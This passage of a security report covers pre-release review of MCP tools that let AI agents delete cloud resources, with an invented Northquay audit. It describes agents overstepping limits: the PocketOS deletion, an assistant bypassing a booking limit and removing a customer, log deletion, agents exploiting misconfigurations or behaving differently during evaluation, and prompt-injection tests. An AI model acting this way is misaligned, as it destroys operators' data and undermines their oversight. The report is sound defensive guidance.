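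OpenAI's newer rule is safer for deciding when to ask the user, because neither the host nor the model can predict whether anyone will notice a mistake in time to undo it. But under this rule the label, like MCP's, doesn't distinguish a recoverable deletion from a permanent one. The tool's description is a better place to state the undo period, and OpenAI already requires descriptions to explain side effects and limitations.

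A developer who publishes one set of labels for both directories should use the broadest definition and mark both of these tools destructive. Customers should be wary of `destructiveHint: false` on a delete tool, because its developer may have followed the older definition and chosen that label because deleted items go to a recycle bin.

### One tool or thousands

Some cloud companies build the kind of tool that the directories forbid, such as AWS's `aws___call_aws`. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes a server that covers the company's entire API with two tools, `search()` and `execute()`. The model looks up the operations it needs and writes code that calls them, which the server runs.

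Neither design seems to meet the directories' rules. Anthropic forbids a catch-all tool that mixes reading and writing. OpenAI requires a separate tool for every operation the model can call, and rules out discovering operations and then running them through a "generic executor". Cloudflare's two tools closely match that description. Customers can still use both servers, because hosts also accept servers from outside their directories. AWS shows how to add its server to Claude Code with a single command.

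The cloud companies' main argument is about how much of the model's context tool definitions take up. Cloudflare compared three ways of offering the 2,594 operations in its API by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) each one uses.

| Design | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for each operation, with full input schemas | 2,594 | About 1,170,000 |
| A tool for each operation, with required inputs only | 2,594 | About 244,000 |
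| `search()` and `execute()` | 2 | About 1,000 |

At the same average length, separate tools for AWS's 15,000 operations would take nearly seven million tokens. These comparisons overstate the advantage of the catch-all design, because few agents need every operation and a developer could publish just twenty tools for a particular job. But someone would have to predict the job to choose those twenty, and an agent that lacks a tool may use the command line instead. AWS also says that a short, predictable tool list reduces hallucination, and that its server can support new operations within days of their launch.

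With a catch-all tool, the platform's permissions have to set the limits. Cloudflare runs the model's code in a sandbox but warns that the sandbox does not replace authorization, and its users choose which permissions to grant when they sign in. On AWS, an administrator can set the limits with context keys or in the agent's role. Limits in the role also apply on the command line. Leaving out a delete tool stops only calls through the integration's server, and the agent at PocketOS did not need such a tool.

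The directories' approach is better for people without an administrator, who are unlikely to write a permission policy before using an integration. With separate tools, the host can ask for approval before running `delete_volume` but allow reads without asking, and the user can turn the delete tool off. A single tool that both reads and deletes needs the destructive label, so a host that honours the label would tire users by prompting them for every read.

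A developer could combine the two approaches by offering one catch-all tool for reading and another for writing. Anthropic's minimum is a read-only tool and one or more write tools, so it allows this, but OpenAI's rule does not. If the reading tool's credential had no write access, the platform would enforce the tool's read-only label. The writing tool could still delete anything its own credential permitted, so it would need an approval step and a narrow scope.

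Separating tools by operation doesn't help much when one call can trigger many operations, as with a `deploy` tool that accepts a template or Railway's `railway-agent`. OpenAI's reviewers might treat either tool as a generic executor, but the rule doesn't mention templates or delegated agents.

### What the official MCP registry verifies

The official MCP registry lists servers for any host or catalogue to use, and mainly checks who is publishing under a name. According to the MCP Registry, a publisher who signs in with GitHub can use names that start with `io.github.` followed by their account name. A publisher who proves control of a domain can use that domain in reverse, such as `com.example`. A stranger therefore shouldn't be able to publish under a cloud platform's domain, but can still publish a similar server under another name.

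The MCP Registry's maintainers leave security scanning of the code to others. They remove malware, spam and servers that do not work, but their moderation policy allows buggy servers and servers with security vulnerabilities, because they prefer to leave stricter moderation to the catalogues that build on the registry. A server whose delete tool has a known flaw can therefore remain listed.

*CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the registry's ownership check for container images, a common way of packaging programs. Before version 1.7.9, the check passed an image without verifying its owner if the service storing the image was limiting requests. A publisher could then list somebody else's image under their own name.

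Other catalogues can copy the MCP Registry's entries and add their own information, such as user ratings, download counts and security scan results. The same server may therefore look more thoroughly reviewed in one catalogue than in another. When the registry removes a server, it only changes the entry's status to "deleted", so a catalogue that doesn't refresh its copy may keep offering the server.

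| | MCP registry | Anthropic, Community | Anthropic, Verified | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub account or domain | Paid Claude plan | Paid Claude plan | Verified person or business |
| Proof of a domain | Only for domain-based names | None | None | Required |
| Check of tools before listing | None | Automated scan | Automated scan and a test of every tool | Automated scan and the developer's test cases |
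| Check after listing | Removal of malware, spam and broken servers | Ongoing review, no stated schedule | Ongoing review, no stated schedule | Daily scan of definitions |

### What a listing leaves to the customer

None of these checks establishes what a customer's own credential can delete, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers use test accounts and customers connect their real ones. A `delete_volume` tool can do little harm for a user with one test volume, but could be disastrous for an administrator. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner adds a connector for the whole organisation and each member then signs in with their own account, so what the connector can delete may differ between members.

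The directories encourage narrower access. Anthropic requires OAuth for connectors that need a sign-in, and OpenAI's submission form has no way to connect a server with an API key. Users therefore normally see a consent screen, and Anthropic advises them to read the requested permissions carefully. OpenAI requires plugins to request only the permissions they need. But a plugin with a delete tool needs permission to delete, and the consent screen may not show what the server's own credential allows on the platform.

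A listing also doesn't show whether the platform can undo a deletion or whether the customer has working backups. Reviewers cannot know which other integrations will share a session with the delete tool, or whether the agent will have a command line and a token stored on the same machine.

Some organisations therefore run their own reviews. Dartmouth, an American university, keeps a list of allowed Claude connectors and reviews others on request. It treats each connector as a new flow of data that needs its own evaluation, and warns that many can write data as well as read it. The risks it lists include a compromised session and a misconfigured permission. Either could cause a connector that works as listed to change or remove the university's data.

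## What should a security review include before release?

A review before release must establish what the customer's credential can delete, who would approve a deletion and whether anyone could undo it, none of which is clear from a directory listing. There is plenty of published guidance, but it covers some steps of the review much better than others.

### The published guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has three documents on MCP. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) is for customers and emphasises human oversight and least privilege, which means giving software only the access its task requires. *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* is for server developers. According to FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, it ends with a list of controls a server needs before it goes into production. The *MCP Top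 10*, still in beta, lists ten risks, including exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time and missing audit logs. MCP's maintainers also publish *Security Best Practices*, which deals largely with consent and credential handling.

Governments have published broader advice. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of the six, the US National Security Agency (NSA), published a guide to MCP later that month, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In October, the NSA, the US standards agency NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary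 and mainly address organisations that train and test such systems, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

All these documents favour narrow permissions, and most call for human oversight, isolation and detailed logs. The six agencies also treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement with this view among respondents to a US government consultation, who nevertheless thought the usual principles needed adapting. A company can therefore add agent checks to its existing release review.

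A review needs to cover both security threats and an agent's own mistakes, because the documents differ in which they emphasize. Most of OWASP's ten risks involve an attacker or a security flaw, and none is simply an agent that deletes the wrong thing while trying to help, as happened at PocketOS. NIST, NSA and CISA concentrate on that kind of accident. They define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, which excludes a deletion caused by prompt injection.

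Government guidance also differs over whether an agent should have a delete tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which seems to exclude deleting anything in production. Yet the same guidance recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and the NSA's MCP guide gives advice for "high-stakes or production environments". The agencies apparently prefer low-risk uses but expect organisations to use agents for riskier tasks too.

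OWASP's development guide is the clearest on who should ask for confirmation. According to ogwilliam's *A Practical Guide to MCP Security*, OWASP's guide has the server pause for the user's explicit confirmation before an action such as deleting a database. The joint guidance does not specify whether the host or the server should ask, but it requires that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

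Some of this advice will soon be out of date. The NSA cites the November 2025 revision of MCP, so its remarks on sessions apply less well to the current protocol, which is stateless. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August and is still preparing formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which classifies attacks on agents, is a draft open for comment until 18 December.

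The government documents recommend practices but seldom specify what counts as a pass. FlowHunt suggests a strict rule for OWASP's checklist that a control passes only if someone has implemented and verified it, and a partial control fails. The rule suits destructive tools because a confirmation that works in only some hosts is a partial control. The pass and fail criteria in the eight steps below apply this rule to the failures described earlier.

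### 1. List every reachable operation

The NSA recommends an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, with their versions. For a destructive integration, the inventory also has to list the operations each tool can perform.

The reviewer starts with the tool list that the host receives when using the credential and software versions planned for release, because both can change the list. A tool like `delete_volume` needs only one entry in the review, but a tool that accepts a web request, a database query, a script, a deployment template or a request in ordinary language needs an entry for every operation it can trigger. The platform's API reference shows which operations exist, and the credential's permissions limit which of them the tool can trigger.

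The reviewer then looks for ways the agent could bypass the integration, such as a command line, other servers in the same session, or tokens saved where the agent can read them. The NSA also advises organisations to scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers, which OWASP calls shadow servers.

The list of operations passes if a second person can reproduce it from the running system. An entry such as "makes API calls" fails because it doesn't name the operations, so nobody can assess their risk. A list copied from the vendor's documentation also fails, because it may describe a different version.

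### 2. Classify each operation by effect and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The server's `destructiveHint` can't replace this classification, because it doesn't indicate whether an action can be reversed.

| Class | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | List the volumes in a project | Whether the result contains secrets or personal data |
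| Adds | Create a new volume | Cost, and whether it exposes anything to the internet |
| Changes, with an undo | Delete a volume that the platform keeps for 48 hours | Who can undo it, for how long, and what stays offline meanwhile |
| Changes, without an undo | Overwrite a database that has no backup | What the customer would lose |
| Weakens a safeguard | Delete a backup or log, or turn off deletion protection | Which later mistakes would become permanent |

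The last class needs separate treatment because these operations may not destroy customer data directly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a user asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the user doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

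To pass, each classification must be supported by a trial or a specific statement from the platform. The reviewer should treat an operation as irreversible until somebody has shown otherwise. An operation's name is not sufficient evidence, because `create` and `update` operations can replace things. A general-purpose tool can have a single rating only if that rating reflects the worst operation the tool can reach.

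### 3. Check the credentials and separate production from testing

For a remote integration, the reviewer tests both the token the host sends to the server and the credential the server uses on the platform. To test token handling, the reviewer sends the server a token issued for a different server. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to refuse it.

The reviewer can check the platform credential by creating a disposable volume in the production account and trying to delete it with the credential meant for testing. The check passes only if the platform itself refuses, because a bug or another route to the API would bypass any protection in the server's code or the model's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls with the expectation that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so the reviewer should assume that the agent will use any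 token it can read.

Permissions also tend to grow, which is the second risk on OWASP's list. The joint guidance recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. For example, after a person approves the deletion of `vol-42`, the server could obtain a credential that permits only that deletion and expires within minutes. The guidance also bars agents from changing their own privileges. The reviewer can test this by using the agent's credential to request a wider role.

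Some platforms don't offer credentials this narrow. The usual substitute is a separate account for production. If an agent on such a platform needs to work in production, the reviewer has to give more weight to the next two steps.

### 4. Check that a person approves and that the call fails closed

The reviewer tests the approval step with a disposable volume, under the conditions in which approvals tend to fail:

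- The host cannot relay the server's question.
- The agent runs overnight with nobody present.
- The user declines, closes the dialog or doesn't answer.
- The agent reuses an approval after the first deletion.
- The agent obtains approval for one volume and then names another.

After each run, the reviewer checks on the platform whether the volume still exists, since the agent's report may be wrong. For the reuse test, the reviewer recreates the volume under the same name, if the platform allows it, and checks that the new volume is not deleted. The NSA recommends expiry times and protection against replayed messages for similar reasons.

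The integration fails if even one deletion occurs in any of these runs. It also fails if the model can set the `confirm` argument itself, even when the tool's description includes a clear instruction to ask first, or if host code answers the confirmation question automatically.

A working dialog can be useless if people stop reading it, and the approval measurements suggest they do. The reviewer should therefore run the agent through an ordinary day's work and count the prompts. The joint guidance and the NSA's guide set no maximum number of prompts. If most prompts are for harmless reads, the team should exempt those reads from approval before release so that the deletion prompts stand out. A deletion prompt should identify the resource in terms its owner would recognise.

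### 5. Test undo and backups

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, but they give little detail on recovering data. Their rollback advice covers returning an agent to known-good behaviour, which wouldn't restore a customer's lost orders. The incidents are a better guide to recovering data.

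To test recovery, the reviewer fills a disposable database with known records and destroys them in three ways: deleting the volume, deploying a template that replaces the database, and overwriting the records while leaving the volume in place. Soft delete may make a deleted volume recoverable without protecting overwritten records. After each loss, someone who would be on duty in a real incident restores the data, and the reviewer compares the restored records with the originals and notes how long the restore took.

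A restore test passes if the records match and the business could have tolerated the delay. A vendor's promise of daily backups isn't enough, and neither is a copy that only the platform's staff can reach. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from such copies, but neither could have counted on it.

Finally, the reviewer uses the agent's credential to try to delete the backup and to shorten its retention period. If either attempt succeeds, the backup fails the review, even if the restore worked.

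### 6. Test misread tasks and untrusted content

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about a person who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant got round the booking system's time limit and removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what the user wanted by taking an action that the user hadn't approved and that it couldn't reverse.

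Tests should recreate situations that could lead an agent to do damage, using a disposable environment with copies of the tools and no real data. The user might ask the agent to delete an old project when two have nearly the same name, or to free up space when the quickest way is to delete a database. A credential might fail halfway through a task. To test for prompt injection, the reviewer can plant a harmless instruction about a decoy volume in each kind of content the agent will read, including other servers' tool descriptions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI as the attacker only where it couldn't harm critical systems.

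Each case needs many runs because the same prompt can produce different actions. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, or ten failures a week for an agent that carries out a thousand such tasks a week. According to the joint guidance, agents may also behave differently during an evaluation.

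The reviewer should therefore count how often the agent attempts an unwanted deletion separately from how often one goes through. A few attempts need not block a release if the credential or the approval step stopped every one. A completed unwanted deletion is a fail, usually caused by a weakness in step 3 or 4. Many attempts are a reason to change the model or the tool descriptions even if none succeeded, because each one may give a tired user another prompt to answer.

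### 7. Check logs, rate limits and revocation

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. For a deletion, a useful record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:03:22Z",
  "user": "dana@example.com",
  "agent": "storage-assistant",
  "tool": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-42" },
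  "approved_by": "dana@example.com",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-01T14:03:09Z",
  "result_hash": "sha256:..."
}
```

The exact parameters logged can include passwords, and OWASP lists secrets in protocol logs among its ten risks. The server should therefore remove credentials from the log but keep everything that identifies the affected resource. The log passes if a colleague who wasn't at the test can tell from it who deleted what and who approved the deletion. It fails if it records only the name of a general-purpose tool, or if the agent can edit it. The joint guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs.

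A rate limit caps the number of deletions in a given period. To test a limit of five, the reviewer has the agent request fifty deletions in the disposable environment, then counts the volumes that remain. The limit should apply to resources as well as calls, since one script or template can remove many resources at once.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mechanisms that quickly block or terminate an agent, and drills for using them. To test revocation, the reviewer starts a long task, has the person on duty withdraw the agent's access, and measures the time until the platform refuses a call. An integration fails this check if nobody has tried its documented procedure, or if the procedure is to close the chat window and the server can still use its credential. Revocation comes late in the review order because it can stop a series of deletions but is too slow to stop a single one.

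### 8. Decide what triggers a new review

The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain capabilities without new approval. The joint guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, OWASP's development guide also includes protections against tools that change after approval, including cryptographic signatures.

Other things change besides the tools. Microsoft's account of how it governs MCP internally includes unvetted models and unsafe updates among the ways an agent's behaviour can shift. Not every change requires repeating the whole review.

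| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, definition or server version | 1, 2 and 4, plus 5 if the tool can destroy data |
| A wider credential, or access to another project | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A new host, or new approval settings in the current one | 4 |
| A new model | 6 |
| Another integration in the same session | 1 and 6 |
| A different backup or retention plan | 5 |
| An incident or near miss | Whichever step should have caught it, before the agent resumes |

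To test this step, the reviewer changes one tool's description and checks whether the company's systems block the tool until a named person has looked at it. An annual review date alone is not enough to pass. The company also needs to repeat steps 4 and 6 on a schedule for remote servers, because their code can change without the company seeing it.

### An illustration: the Northquay integration

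Northquay is an invented hosting company, and all the findings below are invented too. It plans to release an MCP server with these five tools:

```text
list_projects()
deploy_service(project_id, template)
delete_volume(volume_id)
create_domain(project_id, domain)
api_request(method, path, body)
```

The server uses one account-wide token for everything. The reviewer tested it in a disposable account with two hosts, only one of which can relay a server's question to the user. By default, neither host prompts the user before a call.

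| Tool | What the reviewer found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_projects` | Returns names and status, with no secrets. Works with a read-only token, which the platform refused to let delete anything. | Pass |
| `deploy_service` | A template with one changed line replaced a test database with an empty one and reported success. Nobody saw a preview. | Fail at steps 2, 4 and 5 |
| `delete_volume` | The server asks the user first, but in the second host it deleted the volume without asking. Staff restored all the data in 12 minutes. | Fail at step 4 |
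| `create_domain` | Labelled as only adding things. When the domain already belonged to another project, the platform moved it and the other website went offline. | Fail at step 2 |
| `api_request` | Deleted a volume and then its backup, with no question in either host. The log recorded neither path. | Fail at steps 1 to 5 and 7 |

In 200 runs with ambiguous tasks and planted text, the agent tried to delete the wrong volume six times. The first host's users declined the four attempts made through `delete_volume`. The other two were made through `api_request` and succeeded.

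Northquay may release `list_projects` with a read-only token, provided it removes the other four tools from the server and the account-wide token from the server's configuration. If the platform offered no read-only token, Northquay should withhold the integration, because a flaw in a server that only lists projects could still expose a token that can delete them.

`api_request` matters most here. Northquay could make `delete_volume` fail closed with a small code change, but an agent blocked by that tool could still send the same deletion through `api_request`. The company should replace `api_request` with named tools for the operations customers need. This would also bring the integration closer to the directories' listing rules.

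Of the remaining tools, `delete_volume` is nearly ready because its undo works. After the fix, it needs a token limited to one project and a repeat of steps 3, 4 and 6. `create_domain` should refuse any domain that is already in use. `deploy_service` needs the most work. Northquay has to separate the preview from the deployment, show the user which resources the template would replace, and block it from replacing anything that holds data. If all three tools passed, the reviewer could approve a full release.

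### Who does which check

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators. The maker of an integration is usually both developer and vendor, and the customer is the operator. There is no separate advice for directories, although many customers rely on them.

| Step | Integration's maker | Directory | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Lists what every tool can reach | Compares the list with the live server | Adds command lines, saved tokens and other integrations |
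| 2. Classification | States effects and undo periods | Rejects false labels | Decides which losses it could tolerate |
| 3. Credentials | Offers narrow scopes | Requires a proper sign-in | Chooses the scope and separates production |
| 4. Approval | Makes the server fail closed | Tests a refusal as well as a success | Tests its own hosts and settings |
| 5. Undo | Builds or documents recovery | Can check only the description | Restores its own data in a drill |
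| 6. Misread tasks | Tests common mistakes | Requires test cases for destructive tools | Tests its own model, data and mix of tools |
| 7. Logs and limits | Records calls and supports revocation | Can suspend a listing | Stores the logs and practises revocation |
| 8. Changes | Announces them in advance | Scans for changed definitions | Blocks unreviewed changes |

The directory column describes what a directory could do, and current directories do less. For example, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a test in which the user refuses a deletion.

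Only the customer can finish steps 3, 5 and 6, because they depend on its own accounts, backups and combination of tools. But a customer can't inspect the code of a server that somebody else hosts, so it should ask the maker for test results on step 4. Because makers have an interest in reporting a pass, the customer can check the results by repeating one or two of the tests, starting with the test on the host that can't relay a question.

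Someone at the customer also has to be responsible for the result. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its use, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent that the organisation can't contain isn't ready for deployment. A small company may have one person for all four jobs and no time for eight steps, so it depends almost entirely on what the maker chose to release.

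### Does review slow useful work too much?

A team that wants an agent to delete old test volumes may reasonably object that these steps take longer than deleting the volumes by hand. Some of the work is also wasted if the tools, the model and the protocol all change within months.

One reply is that security work helps people adopt agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon presented constraints on agents as infrastructure that enables their use. Amazon has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such infrastructure, but Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that security concerns were holding adoption back. Easier adoption doesn't help a team that has already adopted an agent and is waiting for permission to use it.

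It is better to leave the destructive tools out of the first release. Most of the review effort goes into approvals, recovery and tasks the agent misreads, and a tool that can't change anything needs little of that work. The joint guidance likewise recommends phased deployment with gradually increasing access. Users get the read-only tools early while the maker works on the rest. Those tools still need a shorter review, because they can expose private data to other integrations in the session.

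Leaving the tools out can also create risk. People who need to delete volumes will still do it, and some will give the agent a command line and a broad token, which is worse than a reviewed `delete_volume` tool with a narrow credential and a working undo. A read-only first release therefore makes most sense for an integration offered to many unknown customers, whose credentials and backups the maker can't check. Inside a company whose engineers already let agents delete things from the command line, the team should review one narrow delete tool first, release it when it passes, and revoke the agent's broad token the same day.
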